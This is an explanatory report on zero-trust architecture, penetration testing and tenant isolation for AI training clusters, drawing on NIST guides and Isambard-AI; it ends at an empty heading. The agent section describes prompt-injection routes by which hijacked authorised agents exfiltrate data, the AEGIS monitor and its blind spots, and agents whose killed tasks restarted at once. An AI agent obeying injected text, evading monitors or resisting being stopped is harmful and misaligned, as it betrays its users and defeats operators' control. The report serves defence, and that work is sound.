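# Zero-trust architecture and penetration testing for AI training infrastructure

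## Training clusters, zero trust and penetration testing explained

Zero-trust architecture is a way of designing computer systems so that no person, machine or program gets access just because it is already inside the network. In penetration testing, people try to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find out whether its defences work. Both practices developed around offices, websites and cloud services.

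A training cluster consists of accelerators, the host machines that carry them, and the networks, storage and management software that together run AI training jobs. Accelerators are processors suited to the arithmetic of AI, most often graphics processors (GPUs). A single job can occupy thousands of them for weeks. The job produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies the weights has the model.

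### The route of a training job

A training job begins on a researcher's laptop, with the code that defines the model and the training procedure. At Isambard-AI, a British research supercomputer in Bristol planned around 5,448 NVIDIA accelerators, the researcher logs in from the laptop using a signed certificate that expires after a limited time. The connection uses SSH, the standard protocol for encrypted remote login, and goes to a jump host, a stripped-down machine that only passes SSH connections on to the right destination. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) reports that the firewall in front of the jump hosts has a single port open to the internet. An attacker on the laptop could take the research code, but the login credentials are usually more valuable because they give access to the next system.

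The jump host leads to a login node, a shared machine where researchers edit files, try out small programs and submit jobs. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) point out in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (SP 800-223) that users of such a node can see one another's commands and jobs, and may be able to use network ports that others have opened. An intruder here can again reach research code, and needs only an ordinary account and the command that submits a job to use the cluster's accelerators for free.

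That command goes to the scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that queues jobs, picks hosts and starts the jobs on them. The scheduler is part of the control plane, the software that allocates machines, starts jobs and changes the cluster's configuration. The control plane also extends below the operating system. Each host's motherboard has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators switch the host on and off, change how it boots and install firmware. The control plane is more valuable to an attacker than any single host because the scheduler acts on behalf of every user, and whoever controls it can start or alter programs across the cluster.

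On the hosts the training itself takes place. The accelerators keep weights and training data in fast memory next to the processor. At each step they compute gradients, which are the corrections to apply to the weights, and then combine them in an operation called all-reduce, so that every accelerator applies the same correction. The traffic is enormous and comes in bursts. Links such as NVLink carry it between accelerators in the same rack, and InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet carries it between racks. This high-speed network is the back-end network. It depends on remote direct memory access (RDMA), by which one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving its operating system in each transfer. The front-end network is a different one: it connects the cluster to users, storage services and the internet. (The division is not always clean. Some sites attach their fastest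 file systems to the high-speed network.)

An attacker on a host could read the weights and data passing through it. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft that adapts the supercomputer guide to AI, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that if nobody clears an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next tenant may be able to read what the previous job left there. A tenant is a customer or team that shares infrastructure with others and should be unable to see or affect them.

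A training job reads its data from storage, often from object storage, which keeps each item under an identifier and offers little more than "put" and "get", or from a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers for speed. The job also writes checkpoints to storage, which are copies of the weights and training state from which a run can restart. It writes them often because hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and the failure of a single host can halt a run of several weeks. A checkpoint is probably the most convenient thing in the cluster to steal, because it is complete, labelled and at rest, while the model in the accelerators is scattered and changing.

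The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists sabotage or poisoning during training runs alongside theft of weights and data, as well as attacks on hardware and firmware. An attacker who wants to change the model unnoticed could plant examples in the training data, edit the code as it passes through the login node, or alter a checkpoint before the run restarts from it. Such changes are hard to spot in large clusters because some defective chips pass factory tests and occasionally return wrong results without an error message, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. A small deliberate alteration could pass for one of these faults. Monitoring outgoing traffic would not catch it either, since no large file has to leave the building.

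### From the perimeter to the single request

The older way to protect these systems is a perimeter, where users must pass a strong firewall and a careful login but can then move freely inside. Its weakness is lateral movement, in which an intruder who has compromised one machine or account goes on to reach others. Criticism of perimeters predates the term "zero trust". The US Department of Defense and its Defense Information Systems Agency worked on a strategy called "black core", which shifted attention from the perimeter to the security of individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a campaign group, publicised "de-perimeterization", the case against relying on a single static defence around a large network. John Kindervag later coined "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester.

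The account that most later documents build on came from NIST in August 2020, as SP 800-207. There Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, start from the assumption that an attacker is already present, and that a network the organisation owns deserves no more trust than one it does not. They set out seven tenets, which come to this in plain words:

1. Every data source and every computing service is a resource to protect. On a cluster that includes the scheduler as well as the weights.
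2. All communication needs protection, wherever it takes place. A request from inside the building has to meet the same requirements as a request from a café.
3. Access is for one session and one resource, with the fewest privileges that will do the job. Permission to read a dataset does not carry over to the checkpoints.
4. The decision follows a policy that takes account of present circumstances: who is asking, with which software, from which device, and perhaps whether the behaviour is usual.
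5. The owner monitors the condition of every device and may refuse all connections from one that is unpatched or compromised.
6. Checks of identity and permission come before access, and they recur while access lasts.
7. The owner gathers as much information as possible about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal and accept that an organisation may not achieve all of them in pure form. The third tenet also allows the check on a requester to have happened "sometime recently" rather than immediately before the transaction. This hardly matters when someone opens a document, but it matters a good deal for a training job that runs for a month, because the tenets don't specify whether the month is one session or how recent a check has to be when no one is at the keyboard to log in again.

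Two components put the tenets into effect. The policy decision point consists of a policy engine, which decides whether to allow an access request, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision. The policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection according to that decision. It may be split into a software agent on the requesting device and a gateway directly in front of the resource.

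Rose and colleagues illustrate the sequence with an employee's laptop and a human-resources database. A checkpoint serves as well. Suppose a researcher on a company laptop asks to read one:

- The agent on the laptop intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
- The policy engine looks up the researcher's identity and privileges. It compares the laptop's operating system, patches and installed software with what the company's records say they should be.
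- It then turns to the requirements attached to the checkpoint, which might include a second login factor or exclude requests from abroad, and to current reports of attacks. It grants or refuses, and logs the decision.
- After a grant, the policy administrator sends the agent and the gateway what they need to connect, such as an address, a port and a session key. These instructions travel on a separate channel from the one that will carry the checkpoint.
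- Agent and gateway connect, and the encrypted transfer begins. The storage service itself communicates only with the gateway.
- The policy administrator ends the connection when the work is complete, or earlier if the session times out, the researcher fails a repeated login or a security alert arrives.

NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide to building such systems from commercial products, lists much the same checks: identity and role, device health, the sensitivity of the resource, location, and whether the behaviour fits the user's habits. It also includes risk assessment throughout the session.

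All of this protects only what lies in front of the gateway. Behind it is the implicit trust zone, where everything already admitted is trusted without further checks. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and then mix with staff and crew in the boarding area without being screened again. The checkpoint cannot apply rules beyond its own position, so the remedy is to move it closer to the resource and make the zone behind it small.

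How small an area each gateway protects depends on practical constraints. SP 800-207 describes one arrangement with a gateway in front of each resource and another, the enclave model, with a single gateway at the boundary of a whole data centre. The enclave model is meant for older systems that cannot work with gateways of their own. Rose and colleagues warn that its gateway may be unable to protect each resource individually, and that users may see resources they have no right to use. *Zero trust ingredients for a modern data center*, a talk by NVIDIA security architect Newburn (2023), describes the same choice in hardware, with coarse enforcement at the switch or node and finer enforcement at the single process or container (a packaged program with its own software environment). In these terms, a cluster behind one well-guarded login node is an enclave, and it may satisfy hardly any zero-trust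 tenets internally even if it satisfies all of them at the login node.

### Why supercomputers trust their interior

Training clusters inherited much of their design, including its reliance on trust, from scientific supercomputers. Guo and colleagues divide a supercomputer into four zones, and the training job described above passes through all of them.

| Zone | What it contains | Who reaches it |
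|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals | Users and administrators, from outside networks |
| Management | Scheduler, configuration, user directory, logs | Administrators directly; users only through the scheduler's commands |
| Compute | Hosts, accelerators, the high-speed network | Users' jobs |
| Storage | Parallel file systems, archives | Jobs, and users by way of the access zone |

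Only the access zone connects directly to the outside. Separate physical networks reinforce the division: one for management, one for high-speed traffic between hosts and storage, and often a third for users. Guo and colleagues highly recommend this separation, which leaves a researcher's traffic with no ordinary path to the baseboard management controllers.

Alam and colleagues write that supercomputer designers typically do not plan for zero trust inside the compute zone and rely instead on a trusted domain, where programs run at close to the full speed of the hardware. The main reason is speed. Operators buy these machines for performance and devote few resources to security tools, and users may value security only if it does not noticeably slow their work. Even at the edge, many sites keep ordinary firewalls out of the path of large data transfers because they cause delays.

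RDMA makes the trade-off sharper. The network card writes directly into another host's memory without going through the operating system's kernel, so the kernel's protections do not apply to the transfer. An enforcement point is supposed to open, monitor and close connections, and the obvious place to put one is the host's operating system, which RDMA is designed to bypass.

Most supercomputer file systems also rely on the operating system of each connected host to check who may read which files. If an attacker connects a rogue machine or takes over the operating system of a legitimate one, there is no second check to protect the data. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue system able to mount the file system has complete control of the data in it. They add that root, the administrator account with full privileges, on one compute node may amount to root on every system in the zones, depending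 on configuration. In that case, the compute and storage zones are effectively a single trusted zone.

A strong perimeter around a fast interior is a reasonable trade-off if the users are known researchers and the main risk is wasted computing time. It seems less reasonable when the storage zone holds a frontier model. Guo and Tomlinson keep the four zones for AI data centres but list industrial spies and state-sponsored groups among the attackers, and they describe clusters in which several tenants may share fractions of the same accelerator. They recommend zero trust so that an intruder who has compromised one component still cannot reach the model. Their recommendation is short and general, and it appears in a draft that was open for comment until 25 September 2026. NIST has given more detailed guidance for supercomputers, adapting 60 of its standard security controls to them in a final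 document in May (NIST, 2026). People disagree about whether such standards should allow a trusted compute zone at all.

Isambard-AI is an example of how far a willing operator can take zero trust. Its designers gave administrators separate accounts and a separate network, put a time limit on every role, and created no account with power over all services. Because they also promised users the full speed of the bare hardware, they could not readily use virtual machines to keep tenants apart. Alam and colleagues describe the design as strictest where someone passes from one zone to another.

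### Scans, penetration tests, red teams and hostile prompts

People often use the names of different security checks loosely, so a cluster's owner may order one kind and believe that another was done. The baseboard management controller is a useful example for showing how these checks differ.

A *vulnerability scan* is an automated search for known flaws. A program contacts each machine, records its software versions and settings, and compares them with a list of published weaknesses. A scan might find, for example, that 400 controllers run outdated firmware. Scans are useful and easy to repeat, but they do not show whether someone could reach those controllers from a login node or what they would gain by doing so.

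A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system to find exploitable faults. The testers work under rules of engagement, a written agreement on what they may touch, how, when, and when they must stop. They would try to exploit the outdated firmware and, more importantly, combine it with other weaknesses to move from a researcher's account to root on a host, then to the host's controller, and then to the management network. The result is either a demonstrated attack path or a failure to find one. Some tests begin outside the cluster. An assumed-breach test begins with access an attacker is presumed to have already, such as an ordinary user account, so the testers can spend their limited time on what the attacker could do next.

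A *red-team exercise* imitates a particular attacker and also tests whether the defenders notice and respond. The team has a goal, such as copying a marked file that stands in for a checkpoint, and takes whichever permitted route seems best. It may ignore the controllers and send a phishing email to an engineer. Most of the defenders usually do not know that the exercise is under way. A penetration test can succeed even if it sets off many alarms, because its purpose is to find faults. In a red-team exercise, the alarms and the staff's response to them are a main part of the results.

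In AI companies, "red teaming" very often means having people or programs send a model hostile prompts to see whether it will give dangerous answers, reveal private information or ignore its instructions. This tests the model's behaviour, not the infrastructure. Even if a model refused every hostile prompt, an intruder could still copy its weights from the storage zone without sending it any prompts.

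Attacks on models and attacks on infrastructure overlap somewhat. Guo and Tomlinson count prompt attacks among the threats to an AI data centre, and argue that defences such as input and output filters belong partly in the infrastructure. They also list distillation, a kind of theft in which the attacker sends a model many queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. But these attacks come through the gateway that serves a finished model to customers, so simulating them doesn't test the login node, scheduler or back-end network of the training cluster.

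### Claims and attempts to refute them

The designers of a zero-trust system make claims about what an intruder cannot reach. Some are explicit, as when Alam and colleagues state that nobody can reach Isambard's management zone directly from any other zone or from the public internet, and that administrators enter it only with separately authenticated, time-limited roles. Others are implicit in the policy, for example that a certificate for the login node does not open the checkpoint store, and that one tenant's job cannot read another's memory.

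A penetration tester tries to falsify such claims, for example by logging in as an ordinary researcher and trying to reach the management network, or by presenting an expired certificate. One success refutes the claim, but a failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that these testers did not get through in the time they had and along the routes open to them. The choice of targets therefore matters a great deal. Assumed-breach tests suit zero trust particularly well because both assume that the attacker is already inside.

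A penetration test can refute a security claim only if somebody has made one. If a cluster's designers made no claim about security inside the compute zone, a tester who moves from one host to a thousand others has only measured the implicit trust zone. The owner can then decide whether a zone of that size is a suitable place to keep the model weights.

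## Verifying people, administrators and jobs

A policy decision point must identify who or what is requesting access. On a training cluster, that may be a researcher on a laptop, an administrator with privileges on every host, or a program that has been running unattended for days. Isambard-AI checks people thoroughly, and its operator has published enough detail to follow a login from start to finish. Jobs are harder to identify, both on Isambard-AI and on other clusters.

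### A researcher's login

Supercomputer centres have traditionally created an account for each user and managed the password or SSH key that opens it. Alam and colleagues did not want to hold user credentials at all. At Isambard-AI the researcher's own university confirms who the person is, and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine, keeps only the lists of who may use what. A login goes like this:

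1. The researcher runs Clifton, a small program written at BriCS, on a laptop. Clifton opens a browser window or displays a QR code for a phone.
2. The browser reaches an identity broker, which passes the request to MyAccessID, a service that connects research facilities to universities' login systems. The researcher logs in with the university's identity provider, the system that checks its staff and students. BriCS receives a confirmed identity and never handles the password.
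3. BriCS looks up which projects the researcher belongs to. A university login proves identity, but only membership of a project gives access to the machine.
4. Conch, the centre's certificate authority, signs an SSH certificate. The certificate ties the public half of the researcher's SSH key to particular accounts and an expiry time. The private half stays on the laptop.
5. The researcher connects through the jump host to a login node, which checks Conch's signature and opens a session.

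Favaro-Bedford (2025) explains in *Conch-quering Federated Cloud SSH!* that a login node that trusts Conch's public key needs no copy of each user's key. With ordinary SSH keys, someone must install every key and remember to delete it later, and a stolen key works until it is deleted. According to BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*, an Isambard certificate lasts 12 hours, so researchers repeat the identity check each day they use the service.

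Under BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, each person has a separate user ID for every project and may use it only for that project's work. Someone working on a protein-folding project and a speech-recognition project therefore has two accounts, and a program running under one does not automatically have access to the other's files.

In zero-trust terms, the portal and Conch together make the access decision, and the jump host and login node enforce it. But the decision can be up to 12 hours old. If a project leader removes a researcher at 9.05 am, a certificate issued at 9.00 am still looks valid until 9.00 pm, unless the operator also revokes it on the machines that accept it. BriCS's documented login steps also don't check the condition of the laptop, although device health is one of NIST's seven tenets. Such a check would be hard to arrange when the laptops belong to many different universities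 and companies.

SSH does not close a session when its certificate expires, so a researcher could log in once and use a program such as tmux to keep the session open for weeks. BriCS forbids this because it would bypass the time limit, and its staff may end such sessions without warning. The login node also closes command-line sessions after 24 hours without input.

### The administrators' separate route

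Administrators do their work through separate accounts rather than MyAccessID. BriCS manages these accounts in Amazon's IAM Identity Center, a commercial cloud service. BriCS's *New Starter Guide* tells new administrators to collect two YubiKeys and keep one as a backup. These hardware tokens serve as the second login factor, so a thief cannot log in with the password alone. A token can also tie its response to the genuine website's address, which makes it much harder to phish than a typed code.

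After logging in, the administrator joins a virtual private network, an encrypted connection that only approved accounts can use, and uses it to reach an administration node in the management zone. Each time-limited role gives access only to particular resources, according to the team's April 2024 slides from the DRI Cybersecurity Workshop. BriCS adds and removes access as an administrator moves between projects.

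The two routes share little, so an attacker who takes over a university's login system can impersonate that university's researchers but gains no administrator account. But this design makes BriCS depend on outside companies for its most powerful accounts. An outage at one of these companies could lock administrators out during an emergency, and a break-in there would be serious.

Logs from both routes go to a security centre outside the machine, so an intruder who controls only the cluster cannot reach them. The workshop slides also describe a network kill switch that the university's security monitoring system would operate. The team said its main aims were to limit the damage from an incident and keep a reliable record of it.

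### What worked, and what has changed since 2024

The designers reported in their 2024 paper that they delivered the system in under six months and ran a trial with 45 simultaneous users. The zones had proved confusing, perhaps partly because their boundaries differ from NIST's. The designers' slides show the login node in the data centre with the compute hosts, while NIST's supercomputer guide includes login nodes in the access zone. The fast network and the parallel file system still lacked encryption.

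The trial is decent evidence that ordinary researchers can cope with the login, but it doesn't show how well the login resists attackers. It also involved only 45 people, while thousands of researchers now use Isambard-AI, according to ACIT's *Agentic Ops* (2026), a case study on a University of Surrey website.

*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial that provided some of the missing protection. The team set aside a group of Isambard-AI hosts and ran Kubernetes on them instead of Slurm. The network hardware tagged each job's traffic with a number and delivered it only to programs with the same tag. The team also provided encrypted storage volumes.

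Neither measure closes the gap that the designers described in 2024. Tags separate tenants' traffic but do not encrypt it, and the encrypted volumes are on the hosts' own disks, so they do not protect the parallel file system. Jobs that use the fast network also still need unusually broad permissions on their host, which Watson and colleagues say undermines the isolation they wanted to create. They present the work as a basis for a production service and still expect Slurm to run the largest jobs.

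### What a job inherits from its owner

A login certificate gives a researcher access to the login node but is not used after that. BriCS tells users that they need not stay logged in while a batch job runs.

On a typical Slurm cluster, the researcher submits a script with `sbatch`. An authentication service on the login node, usually MUNGE, seals the numeric user ID running the command in a short-lived message, using a secret key that every host in the cluster shares. The scheduler opens the message with the same key and queues the job under that ID. When enough hosts are free, the scheduler signals the Slurm program on each of them to start the job. That program runs as root, so it can create a process that runs under the researcher's user ID. The operating system then treats the process as if the researcher had started it directly.

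The job therefore inherits the researcher's file permissions. By default it also inherits the environment variables of the session that submitted it, which often include passwords and access tokens for outside services. The job can probably also read any SSH keys or cloud credentials in the researcher's home directory, because the hosts share the file system.

An intruder who becomes root on one host can usually read the shared key and then forge messages from any user. This is one way that root access on a single compute node can lead to control of the whole cluster, a risk NIST's guide warns about.

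Even when the scheduler works as intended, it passes on the user's identity, not the job's. The storage system therefore cannot distinguish a training run from a small test by the same researcher and must give both the same access. On many clusters, any program a user starts can also read the data of every project the user belongs to, as in the three-project example in *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Isambard's separate account for each project reduces that exposure, though all the jobs within a project still look alike.

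A workload identity is a verifiable identity for a job or service rather than a person. The open standard SPIFFE sets out a common way to issue one. A process requests an identity from a trusted program on its host. The program looks up which job the process belongs to, using the operating system or the scheduler, and issues a certificate naming that job. The certificate may be valid for only an hour, and the process fetches a new one before it expires.

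The storage service can then apply a rule such as "this job may read one dataset and write to one checkpoint folder". A thief who copies the job's certificate and private key to another machine can read that dataset and tamper with those checkpoints for the rest of the hour, but cannot open the researcher's other files or use the scheduler.

Some systems tie a credential to the process that uses it, so a thief cannot use it elsewhere. In the Kubernetes trial, permission to use a network tag belonged to a container's network namespace, a label that the operating system assigns from outside and the container cannot change. As a preliminary penetration test, Watson and colleagues gave a third container the identifiers that two others were using and had it try to listen to their traffic. It could not open a connection because it was in the wrong namespace. This was a single check by the people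 who had built the system, but it directly tested whether another container could use stolen identifiers.

### A run that lasts thirty days

If a researcher at Isambard-AI logs in at 9 a.m. and starts a 30-day training run, their certificate expires at 9 p.m. that day. The run continues because the scheduler relies on the numeric user ID and does not check the certificate.

BriCS's *Job scheduling* limits each job to 24 hours, partly for fairness and partly so that staff can apply security patches without killing long jobs. The run is therefore a chain of at least 30 jobs, each of which loads the checkpoint that the previous one saved. BriCS's *Slurm Job Management* explains how to make each job wait for the one before it. The researcher can queue the whole chain on the first morning and may not need another certificate that month.

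The operator must decide what should happen to such a run if a thief copies its credentials or its owner loses access. The table assumes that the run needs a credential to fetch data and save checkpoints.

| Approach | A thief copies the credential on day 3 | The owner loses access on day 10 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the owner's credential alive | The thief can do whatever the owner can, for up to 27 days | The run fails at the next renewal, if renewal includes a fresh check | A powerful credential sits on the cluster all month |
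| Give the job its own renewable identity | The thief can reach the job's data and checkpoints for up to an hour | The run continues unless a rule stops it | Someone must operate the service that issues identities |
| Stop the job when the owner's access ends | The run continues until someone notices and revokes access | The run stops | Mistakes and false alarms destroy work |

Keeping the owner's credential valid is the easiest option to set up, since a script can renew it, but it defeats the purpose of the 12-hour limit. BriCS treats any attempt to bypass the time limit on its certificates as a breach of its access terms, and the rule explicitly mentions AI agents.

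Giving a job its own identity limits what someone who steals its credentials can reach and for how long. This helps less against an intruder who stays on the host, because a process inside the job can request the next certificate. The identity also works only with services that can read it. An object store might be able to, but most parallel file systems control access by numeric user ID.

The program that renews the identity also needs somewhere to run, and Isambard-AI's rules leave few places. *Placing the Control Plane* (Wright, Day and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in federated learning, where several sites train one model together while each keeps its own data. Wright and colleagues connected Isambard-AI, a sister machine in Bristol and a supercomputer in Cambridge, and each participant received its own certificates to prove its identity to the coordinating server. At each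 site, a process had to hold the site's credentials throughout the project. A job on a compute host ends after 24 hours, and BriCS bans long-running programs on login nodes. Moving the process to an outside cloud would take the credentials out of the site's control. The paper proposes running the process on a permanent Kubernetes service inside the site, but in the demonstration it still ran inside an ordinary job.

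Stopping the run can waste a lot of computing time, though checkpoints limit the loss. A run on 1,000 accelerators that saves its state every hour loses at most 1,000 accelerator-hours, plus the time spent waiting to restart. Automatic stops are also risky because anyone who can get a researcher's account suspended, perhaps by setting off false alarms, can halt the training.

Giving a job its own identity works well with a stopping rule that depends on why the owner's access ended. If a certificate has expired routinely, the run should continue. If the owner has left the project, the current job can finish, and the next job in the chain can wait until a colleague takes responsibility for it. If someone has probably stolen the account, the operator should stop the run immediately and accept the loss, because the thief may have altered the code or the checkpoints. The 24-hour limit helps by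 giving the scheduler a daily point at which to check the owner's status, but only if removing someone from a project also blocks the jobs they have already queued.

### Job interfaces without authentication

All this assumes that the scheduler checks who is submitting a job. Ray, a popular open-source system for spreading AI work across many machines, did not check this by default for years. Its job interface accepts commands over the network, and the cluster runs them. Without that check, anyone who can reach the interface can run any program with the same rights as Ray, and needs no password or software bug to do so.

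In March 2024 the Israeli security company Oligo reported that attackers had been doing this to clusters exposed to the internet since September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the accelerators and found the machines' passwords and tokens for databases, cloud accounts and AI services. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign through the same opening, in which attackers used Ray's scheduling features to spread their mining software across a cluster and used clusters they had taken over to attack others. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet.

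Oligo sells protection against such attacks, and a reachable server is not necessarily a compromised one, so the count is weak evidence of how many victims there were. But the behaviour of the interface is not in dispute. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, rejected the label "vulnerability", arguing that Ray is meant to run inside a network its owner already trusts. That argument relies entirely on the network perimeter, which a single wrong firewall rule can open. Ray's developers added token authentication late in 2025, initially as an option that operators had to turn on.

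Ray can run behind other controls. Watson and colleagues used it in their Isambard-AI trial to serve a large language model inside a Kubernetes cluster that supplied its own access rules and network separation. In this setup, the safety of the job interface depends on those outer controls.

### Agents with valid credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out with tools such as a command line. Researchers increasingly use agents to write code and manage jobs on supercomputers. Slides for a July 2026 talk, published by ACIT (2026), list the problems this has caused on Isambard-AI. Several processes at a time queried the job queue ten times a second, enough to saturate the scheduler. Login nodes filled with hundreds of copies of a command that lists running programs, at most 477. When staff killed an agent's tasks, they restarted instantly.

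These were probably accidents, but the agents were using valid accounts. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, states that agents run every command under the user's personal account and that the user is responsible for those commands. BriCS tells researchers to run agents on their own computers, review the commands, and never give an agent an SSH private key or a persistent connection. For agents that work unsupervised, Berkeley Lab recommends a sandbox and a short-lived token that covers only the task. Rules like these depend on users following them, and reviewing every command removes much of the reason for using an agent.

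A deliberate attack is harder to catch. Language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data, so an attacker can hide a command in a file that an AI agent will read, which is called prompt injection. Li and colleagues call an agent compromised in this way a hijacked authorised agent. It has the user's credentials and permissions, so it passes every identity check. It can also send stolen data out in its normal encrypted traffic to the company that hosts its language model.

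Shared clusters offer several places to hide such a command. Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack:

- a poisoned file in shared project storage;
- a file left in a temporary folder by another user's job on the same host;
- a compromised tool that returns hidden instructions;
- two hijacked agents working together, one placing data in a shared folder and the other sending it out.

AEGIS, a proposed system, checks what an agent does as well as who started it. Before the job begins, someone writes a profile of permitted behaviour: which folders the agent may read, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run, and how much data it may send. A language model can draft the profile from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's Slurm number so an attacker cannot substitute a looser one.

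A monitor on each host then records the agent's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or making a network connection. Once a second it sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the profile. The verifier also looks across agents, and raises an alert when one writes to a place from which another soon reads. The response depends on how serious the violation is. AEGIS can slow the job down, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or kill it and revoke its credentials. Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation. (Hardware attestation, by contrast, is evidence about the firmware and software a machine is running.)

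On a real 256-core host, AEGIS detected each of the four attacks in all three attempts. Detection took about half a second, largely because the attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting interval. In a separate controlled test on recorded attacks, three conventional defences each caught two of the four, and a system that analysed each agent's behaviour individually caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms on six harmless workflows containing 42 actions.

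The tests were small, and the same team designed the attacks and the defence. AEGIS scored four out of four in the controlled tests only with an optional component that searches for known injection phrases. This component is off by default, and without it AEGIS missed the compromised tool. Li and colleagues criticise other defences for relying on known patterns that attackers can disguise, and the same criticism applies to this component.

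AEGIS also detects an attack only after the first harmful action. Typically, between 50 and 519 bytes had left before the attack was detected. That is tiny compared with a set of model weights, but the secret part of a modern SSH key is only 32 bytes long, so AEGIS is better suited to stopping a large theft than to protecting a key or password.

The overhead at scale is uncertain. The verifier used about 0.04 per cent of the processor, but the monitor slowed file opening and reading by 24 and 28 per cent in tests that did nothing else. Li and colleagues regard these slowdowns as worst cases. Their estimates of about 4 per cent for up to 500 agents are based on the controlled tests, not a working cluster, and they accept that a single central verifier may not suit systems with thousands of hosts.

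A vague or generous profile weakens the whole scheme, since AEGIS accepts anything the profile allows. Li and colleagues want people to review profiles wherever the stakes are high. They also assume that the operating system and the scheduler are sound, so an intruder with root on the host could hide activity from the monitor. On a training cluster, the monitor's byte count would probably also miss data leaving a host over the back-end network, because the monitor tracks requests to the operating system, which RDMA transfers bypass.

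## Separating users on shared machines and networks

Identity checks let an operator know whose job is running, but the operator also has to separate jobs from one another on the hosts, the front-end network and the back-end network. On a rented training cluster, those jobs may belong to competing companies, and tenants who never share a host may still be able to reach each other over a shared network.

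### Four ways to divide a cluster

A provider can choose how much hardware its tenants share. More sharing is cheaper because processors that one tenant leaves idle can serve another. The table lists four common arrangements, from the most sharing to the least.

| Arrangement | What the tenants still share | A single failure that exposes a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on a shared host | The operating system's kernel, the accelerator driver, the hardware | A flaw that gives a program in one container root on the host |
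| Virtual machines on a shared host | The hypervisor and the hardware | A flaw that lets a program break out of its virtual machine |
| Dedicated hosts, shared control plane | The scheduler, the cluster's database, cluster-wide services | One stolen or over-broad administrator credential |
| Dedicated hosts, separate control planes | Networks, storage, the provider's own management systems | A wrong network setting, or tampered firmware left by the last tenant |

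Containers on one host are ordinary processes that share a kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel restricts which files, programs and network connections each container can see. Anyone who becomes root on the host can read the memory and files of every container on it. Attackers can target the kernel or the software that sets up containers, which also runs with high privileges. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, in NVIDIA's container toolkit. A crafted container image could use it to run code as root on the host.

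Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a smaller program underneath, the hypervisor, divides the physical machine between several virtual machines. An attacker who takes over one virtual machine's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. Nanos and colleagues consider virtual machines alone a less serious weakness than containers alone, though still risky. Putting each tenant's containers inside a separate virtual machine is safer than either, because the attacker then has to exploit two flaws.

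Dedicated hosts prevent tenants from attacking each other on the same machine. But if all the tenants use one Kubernetes control plane, they share its API server (the program that receives every request to change the cluster), its scheduler and the database that holds its configuration and passwords. An intruder with administrator rights on the control plane can start a program on any tenant's host. Some products instead give each tenant a virtual control plane on top of shared hosts. Each customer appears to have a private cluster, but its containers may run on the same kernel as another customer's.

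Tenants share the least when each has a separate control plane on dedicated hosts. They still share the provider's switches, storage servers, baseboard management controllers and the system that prepares a machine for its next customer. A failure in this equipment often gives the attacker less to begin with, perhaps a list of a neighbour's machines or a connection to one of them, but a tenant who reaches the management controllers may be able to reinstall a neighbour's hosts. According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier AI companies generally rent whole physical machines, insist on zero-trust policies and give the provider only read access to their systems.

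Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if one mistake directly exposes another tenant's data. None of the four arrangements reliably prevents this on its own, so each needs a second barrier, and the network is the obvious place for one.

### Default-deny rules on the front-end network

On the front-end network, a provider can give each tenant its own virtual network, usually with VXLAN, which wraps every packet in an outer packet carrying the tenant's network number. Machines in different virtual networks have no route to one another unless someone creates one. Some providers instead put all their tenants on one network and rely on firewalls to separate them, so a single missing rule can connect two tenants.

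Default deny, which means the network drops every connection that no rule allows, is a useful principle inside a tenant's network and between tenants who share a Kubernetes cluster. The smallest unit of work in Kubernetes is the pod, one or more containers that run together. By default, however, Kubernetes allows every pod to connect to every other pod in the cluster.

A Kubernetes namespace does not by itself isolate one team's workloads from another's. It groups names so that two teams can each have a service called "trainer", and administrators can attach permissions and limits on resource use to it. Pods in different namespaces can still exchange packets, run on the same host and share its kernel. The network namespace that Watson and colleagues used in their Isambard-AI trial is a different mechanism, which the operating system does enforce.

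To isolate a namespace, an administrator adds network policies. The first selects every pod in the namespace and allows no traffic in or out. Further policies then allow the connections the work needs. A training job, for example, might need to look up names in the cluster's directory, read from one storage service and send measurements to a monitoring server. All other connections fail, including those from other pods in the cluster.

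This arrangement commonly fails in three ways. A policy that covers only incoming connections leaves outgoing ones open. Kubernetes stores policies but relies on a separate network plug-in to enforce them, so they have no effect with a plug-in that doesn't support them. The policies also apply only to pods, so the host's own services, such as the kubelet (the agent that starts containers on each host), need a separate firewall.

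In training clusters, pods usually reach the back-end network through a second network card or a slice of one, but ordinary Kubernetes network policies govern only the first card. A cluster can therefore have perfect default-deny rules on its front-end network while its accelerators exchange data over the back-end network, where none of those rules apply.

### How RDMA works, and what the operating system misses

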